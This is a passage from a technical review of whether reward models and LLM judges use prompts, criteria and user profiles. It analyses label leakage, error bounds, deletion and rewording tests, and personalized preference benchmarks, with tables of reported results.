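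The comparison is unfair because of label leakage. Whoever wrote the context knew which answer was preferred, so the context can reveal it. Suppose every visitor had chosen by tossing a coin. No context written beforehand could predict their choices, and accuracy would stay at 50%. But a writer who knew which response had won could still find something in its favour, such as "gives a concrete example". Any judge able to spot the example would then score well above 50%, even though the visitors had no criterion.

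The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo forbade criteria that answered any part of the prompt. This is only a partial safeguard, because a criterion can reveal which response was preferred without answering the prompt. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria contain privileged information, and suggest that a more legitimate use would be to infer a lasting user profile from past choices. Such a profile can be tested fairly on choices that weren't used to write it.

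UltraRM's score of 0.858 still helps show whether the model can follow a criterion, but it is not an estimate of the accuracy a developer could expect on new conversations, where nobody yet knows which response the user will prefer.

The guessed criteria have a milder version of the same problem, since they pass on GPT-4 Turbo's own opinion. It was told to decide which response was better and then write a criterion that would lead another judge to "easily reach the same decision". This may explain why GPT-4 Turbo gained 5 points from criteria it had written itself. When judging, it scored each response separately without first writing out its reasoning, so the criteria gave it the result of a more careful comparison, in which it had reasoned about both responses side by side.

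Later studies with newer judges show the same contrast between context written without the label and context written or selected with it.

| Test and judge | No added criteria | Criteria made without the label | Criteria selected using the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat Hard subset: GPT-4o | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard subset: Gemma 2 27B | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
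| RM-Bench, 300 hard items: Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% |
| RM-Bench, 300 hard items: Tülu 3 8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% |

The RewardBench figures come from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They had GPT-4o write principles and score the responses four times per item, then kept the principles that had led to the correct verdict. Gemma's last gain could come from this selection or from the change of writer, because Gemma wrote the principles in the middle column and GPT-4o wrote the selected ones.

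The RM-Bench figures come from *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026). RM-Bench's hard items pair a correct but plain response with a wrong one that looks more polished. Each judge's underlying model wrote five rubrics per item, and GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they separated the chosen response from the rejected one. Rubrics picked at random made little difference, while highly rated ones raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by almost 14 points. So the judges do use rubrics, but a developer couldn't select rubrics this way for new responses, because the ratings required knowing which response was the chosen one.

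Rubrics from a stronger model can help a judge even when that model hasn't seen the label. On the full RewardBench, Kawabata and Sugawara's trained Tülu judge scored 73.7% with no rubric, 70.8% with its own rubrics and 84.9% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model. Qwen3-32B's rubrics raised the Qwen3-8B judge only from 89.8% to 91.3%. This would make sense if a rubric mostly conveys the judgment of the model that wrote it, which helps a weak judge more than a strong one.

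One way to prevent leakage is to limit what the writer sees. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators write checklists from the request alone so that the responses wouldn't influence the criteria. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a system that learns from rubrics paired with chosen and rejected responses, but writes new rubrics from the prompt alone when judging. Using the chosen and rejected labels in training is reasonable as long as the test items are kept separate.

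### A bound on the error

Pitis and colleagues have a mathematical account of what context can fix. It extends the inequality in the previous section from one context to several. Let p_z be the probability that context z applies and Δ_z the true reward gap under it, with hats for the model's estimates as before. The true gap without context is the weighted average Δ = Σ p_z Δ_z, and the model's is Δ̂ = Σ p̂_z Δ̂_z. Then

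|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p_z |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p_z − p̂_z|.

The first sum is again the error from judging wrongly in a known context, now averaged over the contexts. The second is the error from misjudging how likely each context is, which matters more where the model's gap is large. The bound follows from adding and subtracting Σ p_z Δ̂_z inside the left-hand side, grouping the terms, and applying the triangle inequality.

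Suppose that 70% of the people who ask a question are novices and 30% are experts. The true gap between a plain answer and a dense one is +2 for novices and −1 for experts. A model treats the two groups as equally common and estimates the gap as +1.5 for novices and +0.5 for experts.

- The true average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.
- The model's average is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the actual error is only 0.1.
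- The first sum in the bound is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.8.
- The second sum is 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which brings the bound to 1.2.

The bound is twelve times the actual error because the model's mistakes largely cancel. The model underestimates how much novices prefer the plain answer, overestimates how much experts like it, and gives the two groups the wrong weights. On an ordinary benchmark, where the label follows the average, the model looks excellent because it picks the plain answer and its gap is almost exactly right. But if we add that the user is an expert, it still picks the plain answer, which is now wrong.

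Adding the word "novice" to the prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model is right with or without it. Most helpful context on ordinary benchmarks likewise supports the answer that was already the default.

The bound also helps explain the effect of label leakage. If the context named the preferred response, the first sum would be zero, but finding the right context would be as hard as producing the best response. Criteria inferred from the human's choice partly leak the label in this way, because GPT-4 Turbo was given that choice and did not have to do the hard part itself.

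### Scores reported only with the context

A newer benchmark shows how easily a reward model can appear to use context when it is only judging general quality. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built RABench from 50 written principles and prompts taken from RewardBench. Ten language models responded to each prompt, instructed to follow the principle. Four models ranked the responses, and human annotators checked the combined rankings. RABench contains 1,002 of these rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

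When given the principle, three scalar reward models ordered 63.0%, 64.8% and 71.4% of pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, though this score is somewhat inflated because the model was one of the four that produced the rankings.

The study does not report the scalar models' scores without the principle, so their apparent partial success is hard to interpret. The closest comparison is an experiment on Yu and colleagues' own model. When they retrained and tested it without any principles, it still scored 67.4%, compared with 81.9% for the full version. A model that never saw the principles could therefore match or beat two of the three scalar models. Some responses in the set are evidently better than others under almost any principle, so the scalar models may have used the principles only a little or not at all.

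On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues also gave models the principle that factual accuracy matters more than length and presentation. Their model scored 84.4% on the hard items, the best result in their comparison. But the comparison mixes new runs with scores copied from earlier papers and doesn't include the same models without the principle, so the principle's effect is unknown.

### Asking for nonsense and for bad answers

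Pitis and colleagues also wrote two criteria that should override the existing labels. The Nonsense criterion describes a game in which the response should make no sense and the rating should be random, so they expected agreement with the labels to fall to 0.50. The Negative criterion calls for bad examples and includes the instruction "You should give poor responses higher ratings," so a model that follows it should mostly disagree with the labels. The table compares the results with each model's no-context accuracy.

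| Model | Arena: none | Arena: Nonsense | Arena: Negative | Pref. Bench: none | Pref. Bench: Nonsense | Pref. Bench: Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.888 | 0.597 | 0.467 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.894 | 0.808 | 0.505 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 0.706 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.950 | 0.876 | 0.711 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.575 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.776 |
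| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.727 | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.883 | 0.738 | 0.865 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.606 | 0.289 | 0.589 | 0.800 | 0.678 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.778 | 0.452 | 0.352 | 0.916 | 0.289 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.720 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.854 | 0.493 | 0.309 |

With the Negative criterion added, UltraRM's agreement with the Chatbot Arena labels was 0.719, only 5 points below the no-context figure. If the criterion had reversed every verdict, agreement would have been 0.229, so UltraRM was not following the criterion. Pitis and colleagues conclude that models sometimes ignore the context completely and return their original prediction. The accuracy figures can't quite establish that, because changes toward and away from the labels cancel out.

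Llama 3 70B Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo reversed most of their verdicts under the Negative criterion. No other model in the table scored clearly below 0.50 under that criterion on either benchmark.

The Nonsense results are harder to interpret because the criterion contains two conflicting instructions. Rating at random would give a score of 0.50, but favoring the response that makes less sense would give a score well below that. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.289 on Preference Bench under Nonsense and 0.308 under Negative, as if both criteria called for the worse response. The context clearly changed most of the model's verdicts, so the 0.289 should not be counted as a failure to use context.

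Ties could explain GPT-4 Turbo's seemingly ideal scores of 0.498 and 0.493. Both responses in a pair usually make sense, so a judge scoring them for nonsense might give each 1 out of 10. The random tie-breaking mentioned earlier would then bring agreement to about 0.50 without any random rating by the model. The rate of ties would show whether this happened, but Pitis and colleagues don't report it.

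Scalar reward models also cannot give a random rating, because the same input always produces the same score. The wording of the Negative criterion is another problem for them. Pitis and colleagues gave Mistral RM its context inside a request to write the assistant's next response, so "you" in the criterion would naturally refer to the assistant, which doesn't give ratings.

More generally, these instructions are unlike ordinary preference data, where people almost always choose the response they consider better. The context's effect (d in the previous section) also has to exceed a much larger general lean towards one response (m) than on RPR, where the two responses are about equally good. The low scores are good evidence that context rarely outweighs quality in these models, but weaker evidence that the models neglect context in more usual situations.

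Less artificial criteria can also favour the worse response. For PrincipleBench, *RLBFF* uses labels from annotators who marked whether responses fitted descriptions such as "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing". A developer collecting examples of errors might want a model to find the response that best fits such a description.

### Reversed and misleading criteria on newer judges

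The closest later test is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,000 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether responses met criteria written by clinicians. When another language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, Qwen's verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama 3.1's.

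In most of the unchanged verdicts, the judge marked the response as meeting neither the criterion nor its opposite. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's responses. Sometimes this is correct, since a response that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the intended meaning, but that check would not rule out such cases.

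They also ran a control that kept the criterion the same and changed the response. A language model wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge judged both correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both the same verdict in the rest. This judge was therefore poor at the task even when the context didn't change, so context neglect is at most part of the explanation. Still, its verdicts on the two responses differed in 55.5% of pairs, well above the rates at which its verdict changed when the criterion was reversed. The comparison is rough because the responses came from different models, but it suggests that the criterion influenced the judge less than the response did.

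The criterion's wording also had an effect. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 50% for guessing. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this is not necessarily a bias. But it resembles the prompt offset, in that a large part of the verdict depends on the criterion and is the same whatever the response.

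A 2025 review, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, cites earlier evidence that language-model judges often apply their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in their instructions. Such a judge could appear to follow criteria with familiar names but fail when a developer defines one in an unusual way.

Plausible but misleading context can greatly reduce a judge's accuracy. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave their judges the rubrics that GPT-5 had rated poor, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.3% and Tülu's from 50.3% to 39.6%. These rubrics were vague or missed the point of the request, but they looked like ordinary rubrics, unlike the Nonsense and Negative criteria.

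Kawabata and Sugawara responded by training judges to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to disregard the misleading ones. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, the trained Qwen3-8B judge scored 70%, compared with 52% for a judge without this training. The training is sensible when the rubric is another model's guess, but it could backfire when the context is a real instruction, because it counts a rubric as misleading if it leads away from the usual label. A user who wants an unusual kind of answer may supply such a criterion, and a judge trained this way might learn to ignore it.

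## Removing, shortening or replacing the prompt

The tests described so far add something to a reward model's input. Other tests remove some or all of the prompt and check whether the model still picks the labelled response. If it does, the responses alone contained enough to make the choice. These deletion tests are easy to run because they reuse ordinary preference data and need no new labels.

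Results from removing the prompt are also easy to over-interpret. A model that is accurate without the prompt may still use it when it is there. One response is often better by almost any standard, as on Preference Bench, and a reader can usually guess the request from the response, as with a list of office laptops. A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because a response with no request before it is unlike the training data, and that alone might disturb the scores.

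### Cutting a conversation from the start

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 161,000 training pairs, each made up of a conversation and two possible replies. They then removed words from the start of each conversation and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with the first half removed, 68.5% with the first 90% removed and 61.8% with the first 97% removed.

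Dou and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shortcut and judges mostly by the response. But cutting the prompt from the start keeps the latest user message, which is usually the most important part. In one of their examples, a conversation of about 100 words on plant-based diets, the last tenth is roughly "Are there any tips when switching to a plant-based diet?" and even the last 3% mentions the diet.

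Their data support this reading. GPT-4o marked which tenths of each long conversation were relevant to judging the replies, and the relevant parts clustered towards the end. Removing the first 90% of the text lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6 points. So the early conversation adds little to accuracy on HH-RLHF, perhaps because it rarely decides which reply is better. The result with 97% removed is better evidence for a shortcut, because the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing with almost no prompt left.

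Changes toward and away from the labels can cancel out, as with the Negative criterion, so the fall from 72.0% to 68.5% shows only that between 3.5% and 59.5% of the verdicts changed.

Dou and colleagues' most direct evidence of context neglect comes from RPR, the dataset of reversal pairs. When the scenario changed so that the other response became the better one, their model changed its preference correctly in only 19% of cases. UltraRM's net reversal rate on the same kind of scenarios implies that it chose the better response under both scenarios in at least about 55% of pairs. Dou and colleagues' model therefore neglects context severely, but not all scalar reward models do.

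### Edited conversations and the prompt offset

Dou and colleagues also edited conversations by hand so that a response no longer suited them. In the diet example, the response recommends meal prepping, new recipes and perhaps a nutritionist. They changed the user's motive to ethics and the environment, and the final question to one about reducing environmental impact. The response largely fails to address the new question, but its score fell only from 3.06 to 2.91.

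In the second example, a user who needs a laptop for work and web browsing gets a list of three gaming laptops. The list scored 1.52 when the user's last message included a request for laptops "suitable for everyday office work", and 2.36 when the user simply asked for a few more. Dou and colleagues count this as another failure to use context, since the user had said earlier what the laptop was for. But the difference also suggests that the model used the words about office work when they were in the last message. It seems not to have used the same information when it appeared only earlier in the conversation, which fits the truncation results.

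Two examples can't establish how common this is, and both have a technical weakness. They compare the score of one response under two prompts, so the prompt offset doesn't cancel. If c is the offset and f is how well the response fits the prompt, the change in score is

r(x′, y) − r(x, y) = [c(x′) − c(x)] + [f(x′, y) − f(x, y)].

The drop of 0.15 in the diet example could mean that the fit barely changed, or that it fell by 1.35 while the offset rose by 1.20. Dou and colleagues trained another reward model to attend more to relevant context, and its score for the same response fell further, from 2.89 to 1.57. That drop seems appropriate, but part of it could come from a lower offset for the new conversation.

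Adding a second response, such as one about saving energy and reducing waste, would solve the problem by turning the edited conversation into a reversal pair.

The offset may also explain an apparent conflict between the truncation results and *Poolwise*. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 163 multi-turn prompts from HelpSteer2 and scored the final response with only the last user message as context. For 17 models, the average absolute change in score was 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, so earlier turns evidently affect scores a good deal. But if most of that change is the same for every response to a conversation, removing those turns would change few preferences, as Dou and colleagues found.

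### Reasoning problems without the question

Mathematics seems well suited to a deletion test, because a solution's correctness depends on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct. One was an outcome reward model, which scores the whole solution. The other three were process reward models, which score each step, and Xu and colleagues used the last step's score.

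They changed the input in six ways. They removed the question, replaced it with a question from another item, or put random numbers in it. They also cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

In their main experiment on score changes, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question, using questions from four datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, OlympiadBench and GaoKao-2023-En. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Changing the numbers had a larger effect, especially on GSM8K, and so did removing all the steps. When they ranked 4 to 32 solutions to the same question, removing the question also preserved the original order better than the other changes they compared.

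The ranking matters when developers sample several solutions and keep the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved this way, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. For each problem, the Skywork models ranked 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the Llama models ranked 8 by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question | First half cut | Second half cut |
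|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork process, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama process, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

(For the 7B Skywork model, Xu and colleagues print averages of 64.7 with the wrong question and 64.5 with the second half cut. These don't match their scores for the individual datasets, so the table has the means of those scores.)

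Removing the question reduced the Skywork models' gain from selection by 0.4 points or less, but that gain was only 2 to 3 points, so there was little to lose. The Llama models are more informative because their gain was 8 to 10 points. Removing the question reduced it by roughly a quarter, and cutting the first half of the solution reduced it by about the same amount. The results for these two models therefore don't support the claim that the question matters much less than the solution steps.

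The wrong-question results show that the models do use the question. For both Llama models, a wrong question did more harm than a missing one and eliminated the whole benefit of selection. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models check whether the whole input is consistent. A written solution usually repeats the numbers and sets up the problem, so a model can find many errors without seeing the question. A wrong question contradicts every solution, including the correct ones, and leaves the model little basis for choosing among them.

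Some of the score changes that Xu and colleagues present as a weakness are correct. If the 12 apples in a problem become 31, a correct solution to the original problem becomes wrong, and a good reward model should lower the solution's score sharply. Removing the question doesn't make the solution wrong. The size of the score change therefore can't show which part of the input the model relies on most.

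A better test of whether these models use the question would have two solutions with no internal errors, one for 12 apples and one for 31, so that only the question determines which is correct.

### Responses under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored every response in the HelpSteer2 validation set under its own prompt and under four others picked at random. A response counts as matched if its score is highest under its own prompt, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. The table also gives the average drop in score under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations of the model's original scores. The last column is for prompts on related tasks.

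| Reward model | Matched | Drop, random prompt | Drop, related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |

Generative judges also did well in the same test on the older HelpSteer data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 86% of responses, Qwen3-8B 94% and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 96%, so none of these models judges by the response alone.

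The test compares raw scores under different prompts, so the offset could interfere here too. For random prompts, it largely cancels out in the average drop, because a prompt with a high offset raises scores both as a response's own prompt and as a substitute. It doesn't cancel out in a single comparison. It also might not cancel out for the related tasks, because a language model wrote them specially and their offsets could be systematically lower than those of real prompts.

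Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore ran a control that replaced every response with the same polite reply: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." This reply suits every prompt equally, so any preference for the original prompt would come from the prompt itself. Against random prompts, the original scored highest 19% to 21% of the time, which is chance level, so the high match rates depend on the actual responses.

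The control worked less well for related tasks. Each original prompt competed with three others, so chance was 25%. With the fixed reply, five of the seven models were at chance, but DPA-Mistral scored 43% and Skywork-Reward-Llama 47%. With the real responses, match rates were 94% to 97%, so the offset can't explain most of the result, though it probably contributes to the drops for these two models.

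The researchers also tried prompts that were closer to the original, using 170 to 199 single-turn prompts for each kind:

- A sub-question asks for only part of what the original did. The models scored the response higher under the original prompt 69% to 79% of the time.
- A broader question asks for the original and more. The original prompt won 90% to 95% of the time.
- A prompt from a different domain lost to the original 97% to 99% of the time.

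The lower figures for sub-questions are not clearly failures, since a response to the full question also answers the sub-question. The broader questions are a better test because the response leaves part of them unanswered. The models usually gave the response a lower score in this case, but the drop was only 0.67 to 1.19 standard deviations. For random prompts, the drop was 3.3 to 3.9 for five of the models and 1.3 for Tülu. Leaving part of a question unanswered evidently lowers the score much less than being on the wrong topic entirely.

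The results also depend on correct formatting. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the special marker at the end of the input, the drop for random prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use one. A researcher who left it out by accident could conclude that a reward model hardly uses its prompt.

### Off-topic responses and on-topic details

A reward model can be excellent at recognizing off-topic responses and still be poor at choosing between two responses on the right topic. Take the hash-table question from the first section, with its plain and dense answers, and suppose a model gives these scores:

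| Prompt | Plain answer | Dense answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tables, novice | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Hash tables, expert | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Cooking rice | −1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

Both answers score 3 points higher under either hash-table prompt than under the prompt about rice. The model would match every response to its topic, but it would score 50% on reversal pairs because it always prefers the plain answer. Two on-topic responses get the same bonus, which cancels when the model compares them, just as a prompt offset does.

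This is how a match rate of 99% can coexist with the small loss in accuracy that Dou and colleagues found. The replies in an HH-RLHF pair usually concern the same topic, so the model has to choose between them based on their general quality or on some detail of the request, such as whether the laptop is for office work. That is much harder than detecting a reply about the wrong subject.

Real reward models do better than the one in this example. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how closely scores followed human helpfulness ratings among responses to the same prompt, which the offset can't affect. On the HelpSteer validation set, responses rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher on average, depending on which of the six main models scored them. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, these figures fell to between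 −0.19 and +0.21. For three of the models, better-rated responses no longer scored higher.

So these models did need the request to rank on-topic responses well. The loss looks much larger than in the truncation experiment, probably in part because Dou and colleagues kept the end of the latest message. The models and data also differ, and a generic instruction may be unusual enough to disturb the scores by itself. A response that closely follows detailed instructions might look stranger after "Please respond." than a vague one, which could explain why some of the figures are negative.

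Together, the experiments suggest that reward models use the topic of a request very reliably and its details less reliably. Earlier turns in a conversation seem to affect their preferences least, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one model trained on HH-RLHF.

### Rewording that changes the ranking

Reward models can also change their preferences when they shouldn't. For *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some rewrites are natural, such as paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. Others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of the text. A third group is specific to code, mathematics or safety.

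One item asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", while the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The paraphrased request still asks for two species, so the preference should stay the same. Wu and colleagues mainly check the ranking rather than the raw scores, because a rewrite such as adding quotation marks could reasonably lower both responses' scores.

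The tests covered seven scalar reward models and three generative judges, all among the best on RewardBench in December 2024. Every model lost accuracy, and some fell below 50% on the more adversarial rewrites. The scalar model that was most accurate before the rewrites lost first place after 18 of the 28.

On RewardBench's mathematics items, a model can score well without judging the content, because the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model that had learned to prefer the box would also score well with the prompt deleted, since the box is in the response.

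Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model and reported its results by subject:

| RewardBench subset | Original accuracy | Average after rewriting | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Most of the rewrites in *reWordBench* change the responses as well as the prompt, so the drops can't be attributed to the prompt alone. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paraphrased only the prompt, and differences between the paraphrases accounted for 1% to 5% of the variance in reward-model scores. This suggests that the prompt's wording is a small part of the problem and that the rewritten responses may cause much of the drop, although even a small change in score can reverse a close comparison.

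To make the model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained it with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. This reduced the average accuracy drop on rewritten Chat Hard items from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and the improvement extended to rewrites that were not paraphrases. However, accuracy on the original Chat Hard items fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred the more stable model's choice in up to 59% of cases.

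Wu and colleagues did not test whether the more stable model still changed its preference when the request changed in a way that mattered. Zhou and Li's RMGAP could check this. Wu and colleagues applied their penalty only to paraphrased responses, which limits the risk that the model simply reacts less to the prompt. Paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials.

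## User profiles, demographic descriptions and preference histories

Most of the contexts discussed so far applied only to the request they came with. A user profile stays the same across requests, so much of it is irrelevant to any one of them. For example, a user's preference for seeing sources may decide which answer about vaccines is better, but it hardly matters when the same user asks for a limerick.

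### Five synthetic users

Pitis and colleagues extended RPR to user profiles, keeping its test prompts and responses. They drew 20 sets of 20 training items, picked a preferred response for each item at random, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe a user who would have made those choices. They discarded four of the 20 profiles because GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts under them changed too often when the two responses swapped places. From the remaining 16, they kept five, any two of which led to different verdicts on more than 20% of 40 trial items. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the whole test set as each of the five users.

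Given the true profile, Llama 3 70B Instruct averaged 0.796 across the five users, UltraRM 0.746 and Mistral RM 0.707. The version of Mistral RM that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned on RPR's criteria and scenarios scored highest, at 0.803. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.738 at predicting its own labels. As with the Chatbot Arena criteria, it had written the labels after a more careful comparison than it made in the test.

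These averages are harder to interpret than accuracy on reversal pairs. Each item has only one label per user, so a model that ignores the profile could score well on a user who happens to share its general preferences. The fine-tuned model's results show how much this matters:

| User | No profile | Inferred from 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.667 | 0.788 | 0.808 |
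| 2 | 0.780 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.678 | 0.759 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.672 |
| Average of the five users | 0.528 | 0.637 | 0.696 | 0.762 | 0.803 |

The model did best on user 2, but it already agreed with that user 78% of the time without a profile. User 3 is much better evidence that the model uses the profile. Adding that user's profile raised accuracy from 31.3% to 81.5%, so it must have changed at least half of the verdicts.

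The no-profile column also gives an upper bound on the accuracy of a model that ignores the profiles. One fixed set of verdicts matched user 2 on 78.0% of items and user 3 on 31.3%, so the users must disagree on at least 46.7% of items. A model that gives both users the same verdicts can be right about only one of them on those items, so its average accuracy across the two is at most 76.7%. The fine-tuned model averaged 86.7% with the true profiles.

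### Profiles inferred from past choices

In the middle columns, the fine-tuned reward model used profiles that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from 2, 8 or 32 of a user's choices. Profiles based on two choices gave 40% of the true profile's average benefit, those based on eight gave 61% and those based on 32 gave 85%. User 5's profile was harder to infer, and 32 choices gave only about half of the benefit.

The examples for all five users came from the same items and differed only in their labels, so any difference between the inferred profiles had to come from the users' choices, apart from randomness in GPT-4 Turbo's writing. With profiles inferred from 32 choices, the reward model averaged 0.828 on users 2 and 3, still above the 0.767 limit. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that when models were given a user's past choices directly, they kept most of their correct predictions after the labels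 were swapped. The labels may matter more when a strong model first turns the choices into a description.

The setting makes profiles easier to infer, though. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original profiles, made the choices and then inferred the profiles from those choices. A short text determined everything each simulated user preferred, so another short text could in principle recover all of it, whereas real people also have preferences that they would never think to write down. RPR's responses also each satisfy one criterion conspicuously, so a choice between them reveals more than a choice between two ordinary answers would.

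### What choices leave out

A choice between two responses carries little information. Two choices have only four possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most four kinds of user. A choice also doesn't show how strongly the user preferred the response they picked.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that the missing strength of preference is a problem even with unlimited examples. They describe a user by a list of weights θ on features of a response. If φ is the difference in features between two responses, the user prefers the first with probability σ(φ·θ). Let z be +1 when the user picks the first response and −1 otherwise. The simplified transformer that they analyse, which has one layer of linear attention, summarises the examples by the average of zφ. As the number of examples grows, this average approaches

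μ(θ) = E[tanh(φ·θ/2) φ].

The network then multiplies the average by a matrix learned in training and uses the result as its estimate of θ. But tanh flattens when preferences are strong, and one fixed matrix can't correct for this for every user. Sun and colleagues prove that, for some distributions of users and features, the predicted probabilities stay wrong for some users however many examples the network receives.

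Suppose there is a single feature, which one response in every pair has and the other lacks, so φ is +1 or −1. The average is 0.46 for a user with weight 1 and 0.91 for a user with weight 3, so tripling the weight only roughly doubles the average. A network calibrated to the first user multiplies the average by 2.16, which gives an estimate of 1.96 for the second user's weight instead of 3. It therefore predicts that the second user will choose the response with the feature 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. The network still picks the right response here, but with several features the same flattening can distort their relative importance, and then it may pick the wrong one.

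Sun and colleagues' proof about adapting to a new user from binary choices applies only to one simple architecture, because the obstacle is the fixed matrix. It doesn't support their conclusion that such adaptation is "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers. In the example, a network that applied the inverse of the tanh curve would recover the weight of 3 exactly, and ordinary logistic regression can recover a whole list of weights from enough varied comparisons.

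They propose adding response times as a remedy, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. This could be useful even if the impossibility claim is too broad, because developers usually have only a few examples per user and response times would add information to each one.

### A benchmark built from users' posts

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on LaMP-QA, a dataset of users' questions and their earlier posts. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. Each user's profile consists of the ten earlier posts that a search model ranked as most relevant to the question. Each question also comes with about five "rubric aspects", points the user wanted the answer to cover.

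Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, given the question and the profile, with a limit of 100 words. The instructions for the chosen response listed the aspects as things the user expected, while those for the rejected response listed the same aspects as things the user did not expect and the model should avoid.

Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5, and Ma and colleagues had unsatisfactory ones rewritten. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

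| Rating | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Coverage of the user's aspects | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

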